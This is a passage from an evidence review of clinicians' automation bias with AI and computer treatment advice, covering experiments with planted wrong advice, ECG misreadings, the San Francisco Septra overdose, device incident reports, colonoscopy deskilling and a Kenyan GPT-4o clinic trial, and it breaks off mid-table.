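These experiments gave feedback only on recovery, so they don't show how doctors learn about side effects. If doctors learn about them in the same way, a false warning could be especially persistent. For example, if a recommender wrongly labels some patients as prone to swollen ankles on amlodipine, doctors will give them the drug less often, so they will seldom see one tolerate it. If it wrongly labels vulnerable patients as safe, doctors will treat many of them and see the swelling, which gives them a better chance of discovering the mistake. But that swelling takes weeks to appear, whereas the physicians in the experiment saw each outcome at once.

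### Changing a prescription after seeing advice

Goddard (2012), in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, tested 26 general practitioners in the UK's National Health Service on more familiar decisions. The doctors gave an answer for each of 20 hypothetical patients, saw advice and answered again. The advice was wrong for six of the patients. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published the results in a 2014 journal article.

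The doctors changed their prescriptions in 22.5% of cases. They went from wrong to right in 13.1% of all cases and from right to wrong in 5.2%. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, even though the software was wrong 30% of the time.

A rough calculation suggests that the doctors weren't good at telling right advice from wrong. If they were equally accurate on all 20 cases before seeing the advice, then about 35 in every 100 cases began with a wrong prescription and right advice, and the doctors corrected 13 of these (38%). About 15 began with a right prescription and wrong advice, and the doctors changed 5 of these to a wrong prescription (34%). On these figures, the software helped mainly because it was right more often than the doctors.

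*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) found no overall benefit from the advice. In the study, 220 US clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw 5 cases without advice and 12 with it. The top recommendation was good in eight of the 12 and poor in the other four. For example, the software might recommend venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, which guidelines discourage. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had scored each drug for each patient as 1 (best choice), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst).

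| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without advice | 0.357 |
| Clinicians with good advice | 0.384 |
| Clinicians with poor advice | 0.299 |
| Clinicians with advice, all 12 cases | 0.356 |
| Software alone | 0.667 |

Poor advice significantly lowered the clinicians' scores, but the small gain from good advice could have been chance. If both differences are real, the advice has to be good about 68% of the time to break even:

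(0.357 − 0.299) / (0.384 − 0.299) ≈ 68%

The advice was good in 67% of the cases where clinicians received it, which explains why the overall effect was almost zero. The clinicians would have scored much higher by always accepting the top recommendation, but they could not have known this because Jacobs and colleagues told them that each recommendation came from a different model.

The clinicians also showed little sign of noticing the poor advice. They were about as confident in their choices with it as without it, and rated it only slightly less helpful than good advice (3.40 versus 3.52 out of 5). Their scores were lowest (0.262) when the poor advice came with a list of features from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it. A short, readable explanation can evidently make poor advice seem well founded.

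The experts' scores are an imperfect standard because several antidepressants are often reasonable for the same patient. A low score sometimes reflects only a clinician's disagreement with the five academics who served as experts.

### Doses in intensive care

Sepsis treatment rarely has one right dose, so some researchers measure how much advice changes doctors' prescriptions rather than whether it leads to errors. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe fluid and vasopressors for 16 patients each. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, or the AI Clinician's doses with or without an explanation.

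The AI's advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed for the same patients without advice. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted prescriptions by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant. Adding an explanation to the AI's advice made no clear difference. These shifts show that doctors used the advice, but not whether their patients would have been better off.

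Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, included deliberately dangerous advice. They put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, and for each patient chose doses for the next hour before seeing the AI's recommendation. The recommendations were safe for four patients and unsafe for two. One unsafe recommendation was to raise the vasopressor dose sharply in a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The physicians could then revise their doses, and they said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended dose.

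The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses (63 of 76), but they would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones (44 of 152). The 92% rejection rate for unsafe recommendations in the study's abstract includes cases where physicians let the dose go ahead and asked for a second opinion. A senior colleague, if available, would probably have caught most of those errors.

The 83% stopping rate is reassuring, but these errors were easier to catch than most. The unsafe doses were extreme, and *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, a companion paper, reports 93% agreement with the safe and unsafe ratings when other doctors piloted the cases. The physicians had no time pressure and knew that nobody had tested the AI prospectively. They also had to say whether they would stop each dose, which few hospital systems require. Festor and colleagues acknowledge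 that using extreme doses could have led them to overestimate how often physicians would stop unsafe advice.

Unsafe advice still influenced the physicians. After seeing it, they changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were often much further from the physicians' first choices, so moving even a small part of the way toward them could change the prescription substantially. A doctor can therefore reject an unsafe dose and still prescribe more than she would have without seeing it.

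Half of the physicians also provided usable eye-tracking data. They looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but they didn't look more at the explanations, the chart or the monitor. They seem to have recognized a strange dose from what they already knew rather than by investigating, an approach that might not work for a subtler error.

### Survival and side effects in myeloma

Doctors choosing a cancer drug must weigh longer survival against worse side effects. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested how predictions of both affect the choice. They showed 32 physicians 12 versions of a patient with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, along with two treatments identified only as red and blue.

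The physicians first saw the results of a simulated randomized trial, in which patients on the red treatment went longer without their cancer progressing and had about as many side effects as those on the blue one. They chose a treatment, then saw a machine-learning model's predictions for their patient and chose again. They learned how well the model had performed and whether its training data included similar patients only after the second choice.

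In three versions, the patient matched both the trial and the model's training data, but the model contradicted the trial.

| What the model predicted | Physicians who changed their choice |
|---|---|
| Red has the survival benefit but more side effects | 9 of 32 (28%) |
| Red has no survival benefit and similar side effects | 21 of 32 (66%) |
| Red has no survival benefit and more side effects | 28 of 32 (88%) |

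The survival prediction had more influence on decisions, but the side-effect prediction still changed a substantial minority of them. A model that overestimates a drug's toxicity could therefore lead some patients to miss a treatment that would control their cancer for longer.

In another version, the patient was too ill for the trial and had kidney disease, which was missing from the model's training data. The model predicted no survival benefit from red, and 23 physicians (72%) changed their choice. When they learned that the training data included no such patients, their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice again. Two interviewees who discussed this version gave more weight to the model's good overall performance than to the gap in its data.

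Hussain and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with automation bias, because most physicians moved toward the model before they knew how good it was. That criticism is fair, but the study didn't define any answer as wrong, and a good prediction for this patient could be a better guide than the trial's average across many patients. The screen also labeled the trial "Population Level" and the model "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant. All the physicians were 40 or younger and 29 of the 32 were still in training, so the percentages may not hold for experienced oncologists.

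### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

Diagnosis experiments are easier to score, because the researchers usually know what the patient had. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 US hospital clinicians on vignettes of patients with acute breathing failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. It was 2.9 percentage points higher with an ordinary model's predictions and 11.3 points lower with predictions from deliberately biased models. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia whatever their other findings.

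The researchers also showed clinicians which parts of a chest X-ray the biased model had relied on. This gave clinicians a chance to notice that the model was using the wrong part of the image, but it didn't help much. Accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI.

Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (preprint 2025; NEJM AI, April 2026) randomized 44 physicians to receive a language model's advice on six cases, either all correct or with deliberate errors in three. Physicians who were shown the errors had an average diagnostic score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the whole 11.6-point gap came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 23 points in those cases.

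These physicians had just completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the training helped.

Doctors may depend especially on advice when working outside their specialty. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. They also cite a radiology experiment in which specialists rejected poor advice considerably more often than other doctors, though it still led them to make some errors.

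### Benefits from advice, and good advice rejected

Experiments that use wrong advice are designed to find harm, but doctors' decisions can improve when they use a capable language model without planted errors. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues randomized 92 physicians to use either GPT-4 with conventional resources or conventional resources alone. The physicians decided on tests, treatment and other aspects of care for hypothetical patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher on a 100-point scale and took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time might account for part of the gain.

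This trial is probably closer to how doctors consult a chatbot than the trials with planted errors are, because the physicians could ask their own questions and ignore what they didn't believe. GPT-4 is much weaker than current models, so doctors may gain more from the newer ones if they don't also check the answers less.

Benefits are smaller when doctors don't use good advice. An earlier trial, published by Goh and colleagues in 2024, tested 50 physicians on diagnosis. Those with the language model scored only two points higher than those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Many physicians evidently kept their own answers despite having access to better ones.

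Clinicians also rejected good treatment advice. They would have nearly doubled their average score if they had always accepted the antidepressant software's top choice. In the simulated ward, physicians would have stopped 29% of safe doses. If a real system's advice were unsafe in one case out of 20, and doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 42 unsafe doses and 276 safe ones in every 1,000 recommendations. Rejecting a safe dose would often be harmless, because the doctor may have a reasonable alternative, but it would still reduce any benefit from the software.

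*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports a slight improvement when eight clinicians received insulin dose recommendations for 40 patient records, but it was not statistically significant. With so few clinicians, the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

### Doctors who improved on weak advice

Doctors can also do better than the advice they receive. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with 228 US critical-care physicians. The advice, including its mistakes, came from a real model. On the records of 6,928 past patients, the model's recommendations had scored better overall than the treatments doctors gave, but they scored much lower in some kinds of complex cases, where doctors probably need the most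 help.

The experiment used six complex cases. In each, physicians chose one of 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressors for the next four hours. Five sepsis experts had rated every option. The model's advice took one of three forms.

| Advice shown | Best-rated option chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
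| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommended treatment did far better than the recommendation itself. They also did better than physicians without advice, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Physicians who received advice chose the model's exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice. This increase was about the same for good and poor advice, which suggests some overreliance. When the advice was poor, however, many physicians chose a neighboring plan, such as the recommended amount of fluid with a different vasopressor decision. Neighboring plans were much more likely to be among the best options than plans further away.

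Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that an unexpected recommendation made some physicians reconsider the case. One wrote that it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. Lists of alternatives seem to have had less of this effect. A physician who saw several alternatives complained, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence."

This is encouraging because it suggests that a clinician can gain something from a wrong recommendation by adjusting it. But adjustment works only when a good plan is close to the recommended one, as was often true in these six cases. If the system recommended a tenfold overdose, a dose halfway between that and the correct one would still be dangerous.

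### Comparing the effects

A 2011 review by Goddard and colleagues pooled studies that compared people who received wrong advice with people who received none. On average, wrong advice raised the relative risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% CI 11% to 44%). If doctors are wrong in 20% of cases by themselves, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%.

Later results suggest that the effect can be larger. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the error rate rose from 27% to 38.3%, a relative increase of 42%. The older estimate combines different tasks and predates modern AI, so it is better treated as an early sign that the effect exists than as a measure of its size with current software.

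The main experiments aren't directly comparable, because some measured wrong advice alone and others measured a mixture of right and wrong advice.

| Experiment | Comparison | Change in accuracy or score, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues, antidepressants | Poor advice versus none | −5.8 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, diagnosis | Biased AI versus none | −11.3 |
| 44 trained physicians, diagnosis | Advice half wrong versus all right | −11.6 |
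| Goddard's GPs, prescribing | After versus before advice that was 30% wrong | +7.9 |
| Goh and colleagues, management | GPT-4 versus none | +6.5 |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, sepsis | One weak recommendation versus none | +9.2 (not significant) |

Clinicians making diagnoses with biased AI and clinicians choosing antidepressants with poor advice both lost roughly 16% of the score they achieved without advice. The diagnosing clinicians lost about twice as many points, but they also started from a score about twice as high. Doctors who are usually right on their own have more correct answers to lose to bad advice and less to gain from good advice than doctors who are often wrong.

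The trial with 44 physicians had no group without advice, so the difference between its groups includes both the harm from wrong advice and the missed benefit of correct advice.

Across these experiments, wrong advice clearly makes decisions worse on average, while advice that is mostly right often makes them better.

### Experience, training and attitudes

Experience offers limited protection against wrong advice. In the experiments with wrong labels, physicians who averaged more than ten years in practice behaved much like the members of the public whom Vinas and colleagues had tested earlier. In the GP experiment, less experienced doctors changed their prescriptions more often. Among the 86 intensive-care doctors, years of experience were almost unrelated to how closely they followed the AI's doses.

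In the simulated ward, junior physicians stopped slightly fewer unsafe doses than senior ones, but the difference could have been chance. They differed more clearly in how often they asked for a second opinion, which juniors did in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%. The researcher playing the nurse also tried to change each physician's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Only two of the 38 switched from stopping the dose to accepting it, and both were junior. Inexperienced doctors may therefore be reasonably safe with a recommender when a senior colleague is available, and less so on a night shift without one.

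Knowing about AI doesn't reliably help either. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, versus 5% among those who said they were extremely familiar. But as familiarity rose, accuracy tended to fall and confidence tended to rise. Two-thirds of the recommendations were good, so clinicians who rejected nearly all of them gave up more good advice than bad. Familiarity was self-reported, and 20% of the sample claimed to be extremely familiar, so some may have overrated themselves.

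Doctors' attitudes toward AI poorly predict who will follow it, so a hospital can't identify those at risk of overreliance by asking whether they trust the software. In the first wrong-label experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable were no more likely to base treatment on its labels. Nagendran and colleagues also found no clear link between doctors' enthusiasm for AI and how closely they followed its doses, or between how useful they found its explanations and whether they followed the advice explained.

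### Planted errors and real ones

Wrong advice is far more common in these experiments than it should be in a working recommender. It made up a third of the recommendations in the antidepressant and ward experiments and half in the trial of AI-trained physicians. Frequent errors may make doctors more wary, so doctors may miss a larger share of the rare errors in a good system than the experiments suggest.

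Some planted errors are also easier to spot than others. Most intensive-care physicians recognized an extreme vasopressor dose, but poor antidepressant recommendations looked plausible and lowered clinicians' scores without affecting their confidence. A real recommender can make both kinds of mistake, and hospitals seldom know the proportion of each.

Other features of vignettes make doctors look more vulnerable to wrong advice than they would be in a clinic. A doctor treating the 70-year-old with swollen ankles could ask more questions, examine the patient again or wait a week before changing the drug, but the physicians in the myeloma study had to choose red or blue. Participants also know that no real patient will suffer, so some may check less than they would at work.

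But a vignette also puts the relevant facts in one place. In a clinic, the potassium result that shows a recommendation is wrong may be on another screen, and the doctor may have ten other patients waiting. The sepsis physicians in the 2026 experiment spent a median of 106 seconds on each decision, without interruptions.

The participants were mostly volunteers, and few of those invited took part. Hussain and colleagues recruited 32 of 284 physicians, and Sivaraman and colleagues drew 247 participants from contact lists of 1,691. People who volunteer for a study of AI may be unusually interested in it or suspicious of it.

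A doctor's decision is also rarely the last step before treatment. A pharmacist may query the prescription, a nurse may refuse to give the dose, and the patient may mention a tablet that nobody had recorded. The experiments included none of these people except a nurse, played by a researcher, who argued for the unsafe dose.

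## Harm to patients in practice

Experiments with invented patients can't measure whether wrong advice injures anyone. Showing that it injures real patients is hard, because a patient can do badly after a doctor follows a recommender's advice even if the advice wasn't the cause. Suppose a recommender proposes doubling a 70-year-old's amlodipine, the doctor agrees, and the patient later faints and breaks a hip. An investigator would need to establish four things before counting this as harm from over-reliance.

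| Condition | Evidence in this case |
|---|---|
| The advice was wrong | Specialists who don't know about the fall reject the higher dose |
| The clinician relied on it | The doctor had planned to keep the old dose until the proposal appeared |
| Independent checking would probably have caught the error | The chart already recorded dizziness and low standing blood pressure |
| It harmed the patient | The faint was probably a side effect of the higher dose |

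A missing warning can also meet this standard if the software was supposed to give one and the clinician took its silence as reassurance.

Because every condition must hold, their probabilities are multiplied. If there is an 80% chance that the higher dose caused the faint, and an independent 50% chance that the doctor would have kept the old dose without the advice, the chance that the advice caused the broken hip is only 40%.

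### Wrong readings of heart rhythm

Most modern electrocardiogram (ECG) machines print a computer's reading of the heart rhythm, which a doctor is supposed to check. Doctors often prescribe anticoagulants for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. These drugs prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, so a false reading of atrial fibrillation can expose a patient to that risk for no benefit.

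Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, re-examined 2,298 ECGs that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation. The reading was wrong for 442 ECGs (19%) from 382 patients. Physicians did not correct the error for 92 of these patients (24%). As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. In 43 patients, the false reading led to a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation, which could influence their treatment for years.

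These cases clearly meet two of the conditions. The readings were wrong, and the doctor had the ECG trace to check them against. The evidence that doctors relied on the readings is weaker, because doctors also misread ECGs on their own. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomized experiment that measured how wrong readings affect accuracy. Residents interpreted 57% of a set of ECGs correctly without the computer's reading and 48% when they saw a wrong one. They therefore misread 52 of every 100 ECGs with the wrong reading, but would have misread about 43 anyway.

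The same experiment found a larger benefit from correct computer readings, which raised doctors' accuracy from 53% to 68%. In the Swedish clinics that Lindow and colleagues studied, the computer was right 91% of the time for atrial fibrillation and a related rhythm, atrial flutter. At that rate, doctors would interpret about 13 more ECGs in every 100 correctly with the computer's readings than without them.

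Lindow and colleagues also checked whether patients were harmed. Of 988 primary care patients whose ECGs the computer had read as one of the two rhythms, 89 had neither. The records included the doctor's interpretation for 77 of these 89 patients, and the doctor had accepted the wrong reading for 36 of them (47%). Twelve patients started anticoagulants they didn't need, but their records showed no major bleeds. In nine cases the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the reading every time, so independent checking would probably have prevented most of these prescriptions.

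The absence of major bleeding is only mildly reassuring. Lindow and colleagues report roughly 3 to 4 major bleeds per 100 patients per year on anticoagulants. At that rate, twelve patients treated for a year would have about 0.4 major bleeds on average, so a study this small would usually find none. Both studies are good evidence of needless treatment, but they don't establish that it injured anyone.

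Computers also miss atrial fibrillation. The Japanese *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram* reports several patients whose atrial fibrillation went untreated for years because the computer had classified their rhythm as normal. In another case, the computer gave a 71-year-old man a milder diagnosis, and he was told to come back in a year.

### The San Francisco overdose

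In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy at a University of California, San Francisco hospital swallowed about 39 times the intended dose of Septra, an antibiotic. He had a rare genetic disease and had come in for a routine colonoscopy, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, later reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

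The boy already took Septra to prevent infections, and his doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. The computer calculated a dose of 193 mg, but the standard tablet contains 160 mg. According to Isegoria, a blog that quotes Wachter's account, hospital policy did not let the pharmacist approve a difference of more than 5%. The doctor therefore had to enter the order again. She typed 160, but the order form was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The boy weighed about 38.6 kg:

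160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg ≈ 6,200 mg, or about 38½ tablets

The software displayed a warning that the dose was too high, but the doctor dismissed it. *Alert Fatigue*, a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, attributes this largely to colleagues who had advised her to ignore alerts. The order then went back to the pharmacy. *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor*, notes that a pharmacist had to approve every order before it went to a nurse. This check also failed to stop the incorrect order.

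A robot then packed the tablets. The writer Nicholas Carr argues on his blog, Rough Type, that a pharmacist or technician packing them by hand would almost certainly have noticed something wrong.

GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to the nurse and that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the screen confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in a research program, then gave him all of them. According to Ophthalmology Business (2017), she had previously given the drug only as a liquid or into a vein, so she had little sense of how many tablets were normal. The boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

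The nurse's decision comes close to meeting the whole standard. She had doubts but set them aside because of what the computer displayed, and she could have resolved them by asking a pharmacist. The overdose was so large that it almost certainly caused the seizure. The Digital Doctor's chapter *The Nurse* opens with a definition of automation bias. The barcode system worked as designed, since it was meant to compare the tablets with the order, and the order was wrong.

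But a person entered this dose in the wrong units; no software recommended it. The warnings that staff dismissed were correct. Trusting the computer less would have helped the nurse, but colleagues had already given the doctor roughly that advice. The case is strong evidence that relying on a computer can injure a patient, but much weaker evidence about treatment recommenders.

### Defaults, displays and a risk calculator

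In a smaller case, the wrong dose came from the software itself, which makes the case closer to treatment advice. A resident planned to send a patient home on phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, once a day. The prescribing software defaulted to three times a day, and the resident didn't notice. AHRQ reports that the resident also overrode a warning about the high dose, and that the community pharmacy did not question 500 mg three times a day. The patient developed temporary phenytoin toxicity.

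This case arguably meets all four conditions. The default was wrong for this patient, the resident accepted it, comparing the prescription with the discharge note would have exposed the error, and the patient had a side effect. The main doubt is whether the resident relied on the default. AHRQ says the error may have been a slip by a busy doctor who didn't know the system, in which case the resident may never have noticed the default, let alone trusted it.

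Reliance is clearer in a mix-up between Dilantin, a brand of phenytoin, and diltiazem, a heart drug. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* reports that a pharmacy worker accepted diltiazem as the correct drug in the order-entry system. A nurse then saw that the drug cabinet's display differed from a handwritten entry on the patient's medication record, and relied on the display. The display seemed to be independent confirmation of the order, but it came from the same incorrect entry.

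A faulty risk calculator can affect many patients even when no individual can be shown to have been harmed. In May 2016, Britain's medicines regulator warned that SystmOne, a record system used by many general practices, could miscalculate QRISK2 scores. QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and doctors in England generally consider a statin when the chance is 10% or more. A score that is too high can therefore lead a doctor to prescribe an unnecessary statin, which may cause side effects, and a score that is too low can leave a patient without a statin they need.

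A doctor could have caught the fault by entering the same details into another copy of the calculator, but had no obvious reason to do so. Harm would also be very hard to prove. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a true 15% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, but the software reports 8%, so they get no statin. About 150 of them will have one. If statins cut the risk by a quarter, they would have prevented about 37 of these events, but nobody could identify which 37. Harm of this kind can go entirely undetected under a standard of proof that works for individual injuries, even when the total harm is larger.

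### What safety reports record

The FDA keeps a database called MAUDE of reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Researchers who examined reports from January 2015 to October 2021 found 266 about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 184 were about a single model of mammography machine, often involving mechanical faults. Only five were about drug-dose calculators.

Patients were harmed in 43 of the 266 events, and two died. The researchers classified 18 events as problems with how people used the device, and 10 of those (56%) caused harm. Problems with the device caused harm in 33 of 248 events (13%). Use problems were about four times as likely to cause harm, though this comparison partly reflects the many reports of mechanical faults that hurt nobody.

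Few of the harmful events resemble automation bias. In one, a clinician gave the insulin dose that the software recommended but not the carbohydrate recommended with it, and the patient's glucose fell too low. That patient might have been safer if the clinician had followed the recommendation completely. Separately, an anonymous reporter blamed insulin software for lowering glucose too fast and linked it to several bad outcomes, including a death. The manufacturer could not confirm these events, and the report contained too little detail to assess any of the four conditions.

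The database also contains 11 near misses in which users intervened before a problem could cause harm. Some of these users stopped a miscalculated overdose of insulin or radiation. People have less reason to report an error they have prevented, so such interventions are probably underreported.

A later count also found few injuries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for 36 AI devices, of which 458 were malfunctions, 30 were injuries and one was a death. The other 95% of the devices it examined had no reported events. That could mean they were safe, that few hospitals used them or that nobody reported the problems.

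These counts are poor estimates of risk. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* notes that MAUDE often can't show whether the AI contributed to an event. One blood-glucose monitor accounted for 275 reports, but many of its reported malfunctions were user errors, such as using expired test strips.

Errors of reliance are especially likely to be missing. If the 70-year-old faints after the doctor accepts a wrong amlodipine dose, the record shows a doctor's prescription and a known side effect. The software didn't crash, so nobody may think to report a device problem. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists failure to connect an event with a device among the reasons for under-reporting, along with not knowing how to report and a culture of not reporting. Manufacturers submitted 241 of the 266 reports, and they may never hear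 about a bad prescription. Mandatory reporting rules also don't cover decision support that is exempt from device regulation.

Other databases can make the opposite mistake and record injuries that never happened. OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making*, an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, evidently concerns the wrong-label experiments by Vinas and colleagues. The patients in those experiments were fictitious, so nobody was injured, but the monitor classifies the experiments as an incident involving physical injury, on the grounds that the AI led to harm through wrong treatment decisions. The entry's explanation is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone who counts incidents from the monitor without reading the entries would include this one.

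No case from 2026 of a patient suffering a side effect after a clinician followed AI treatment advice appears to meet all four conditions. Published warnings about language models mostly concern possible harm. *Black Box Warning*, for example, describes dangerous advice from an early chatbot, including a recommendation to treat high pressure around the brain with drugs instead of draining fluid, but no patient received that treatment on the chatbot's advice. The lack of proven cases is weak evidence of safety because hospitals rarely collect the information needed to prove one.

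### Losing skill

Relying on the software might also weaken clinicians' skills, which could harm patients later when it is unavailable. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. Some clinics use AI that highlights possible growths on the video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

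The study did not randomize the centers or doctors, and other things changed at the same time. The total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, although the researchers adjusted for some differences between the groups.

After the AI system was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than they found without it in the same months but fewer than before its introduction. If lost skill explains the whole decline in detection without AI, the system made up for only about half of it. A busier clinic or a change in patients could also have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

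Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, and they may instead have searched less carefully after getting used to the highlights. The study didn't follow patients to see whether missed adenomas became cancer, and finding growths on a video is different from choosing a drug. The study's result is a good reason to test prescribers periodically without their software, but weak evidence that treatment recommenders have already made them worse at prescribing.

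### Fewer errors in Kenyan clinics

Harm from software has to be weighed against the errors it prevents. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest studies in ordinary care, covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship.

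The software, AI Consult, used the language model GPT-4o to check the clinician's entries during each visit. It showed a green tick if it found no concern, a yellow bell for advice the clinician could choose to read, and a red pop-up the clinician had to acknowledge. In one example, a red pop-up led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. Penda randomly assigned about half its clinicians to use the software, and it ran silently for the rest.

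A panel of 108 physicians rated notes from 5,666 randomly sampled visits without knowing which clinicians had the software. In the main study period, clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% CI 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, or one fewer such visit in every 14.

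Some of that substantial benefit may be better note-taking. The software encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes had a median of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. The raters saw only the notes, so a clinician who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer would have looked careless. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, though random disagreement would tend to hide a benefit rather than create one.

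Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call, and the study was too small to detect a difference of this size. Feeling better is also a crude measure of good treatment and reveals little about side effects. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they had received the medicine they wanted.

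Staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven in the AI group and five in the group without access to the software. Each group had one death that the software's red alerts might have prevented. The patient in the group without access was a young adult with chest pain. The patient in the AI group was an infant with low oxygen, and the clinician may not have seen the alerts because they weren't displaying reliably at the time.

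Korom and colleagues found no report in which the software's advice actively caused harm. Even if staff had reported every injury, finding none in 20,589 visits would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 7,000, or nearly 60 a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The phrase "actively caused" also excludes omission errors. In three reports from the AI group, the software failed to suggest a safer alternative. One of these patients received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The reports don't show whether the clinicians would have checked more carefully without the software.

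The software's green tick could falsely reassure clinicians, and one who stopped checking whenever it appeared would miss many errors. Physicians found treatment errors in 34% of the rated visits where the final treatment check was green, compared with 68% of those where it was red.

The software also required a good deal of work from managers. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed advocates for the software in each clinic and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. By the end, about 20% of visits in the AI group finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% in the other group. Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes instead of 13.0, which could be a serious problem in a crowded clinic.

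Clinicians with the software may even have gained skill. The share of their visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while the other group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. They seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes without being prompted, although they may partly have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. Unlike the Polish study, this one did not test clinicians with the software switched off.

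OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. The benefit may also be smaller where clinicians make fewer errors. The randomized insulin trial in Shanghai is better evidence on harm from a drug itself, because it measured low glucose directly. Patients had about as much low glucose with the software as with senior specialists.

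## Making clinician review catch errors

Penda's clinicians could overrule the software at every visit, and users of most treatment recommenders can do the same. People usually argue that such software is safe because it only makes proposals, and a clinician reviews each one before the patient gets the drug. This argument has four premises, and each can fail separately. Suppose a recommender proposes doubling the 70-year-old's amlodipine because the patient's blood pressure is still high.

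| Premise | How it could fail | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
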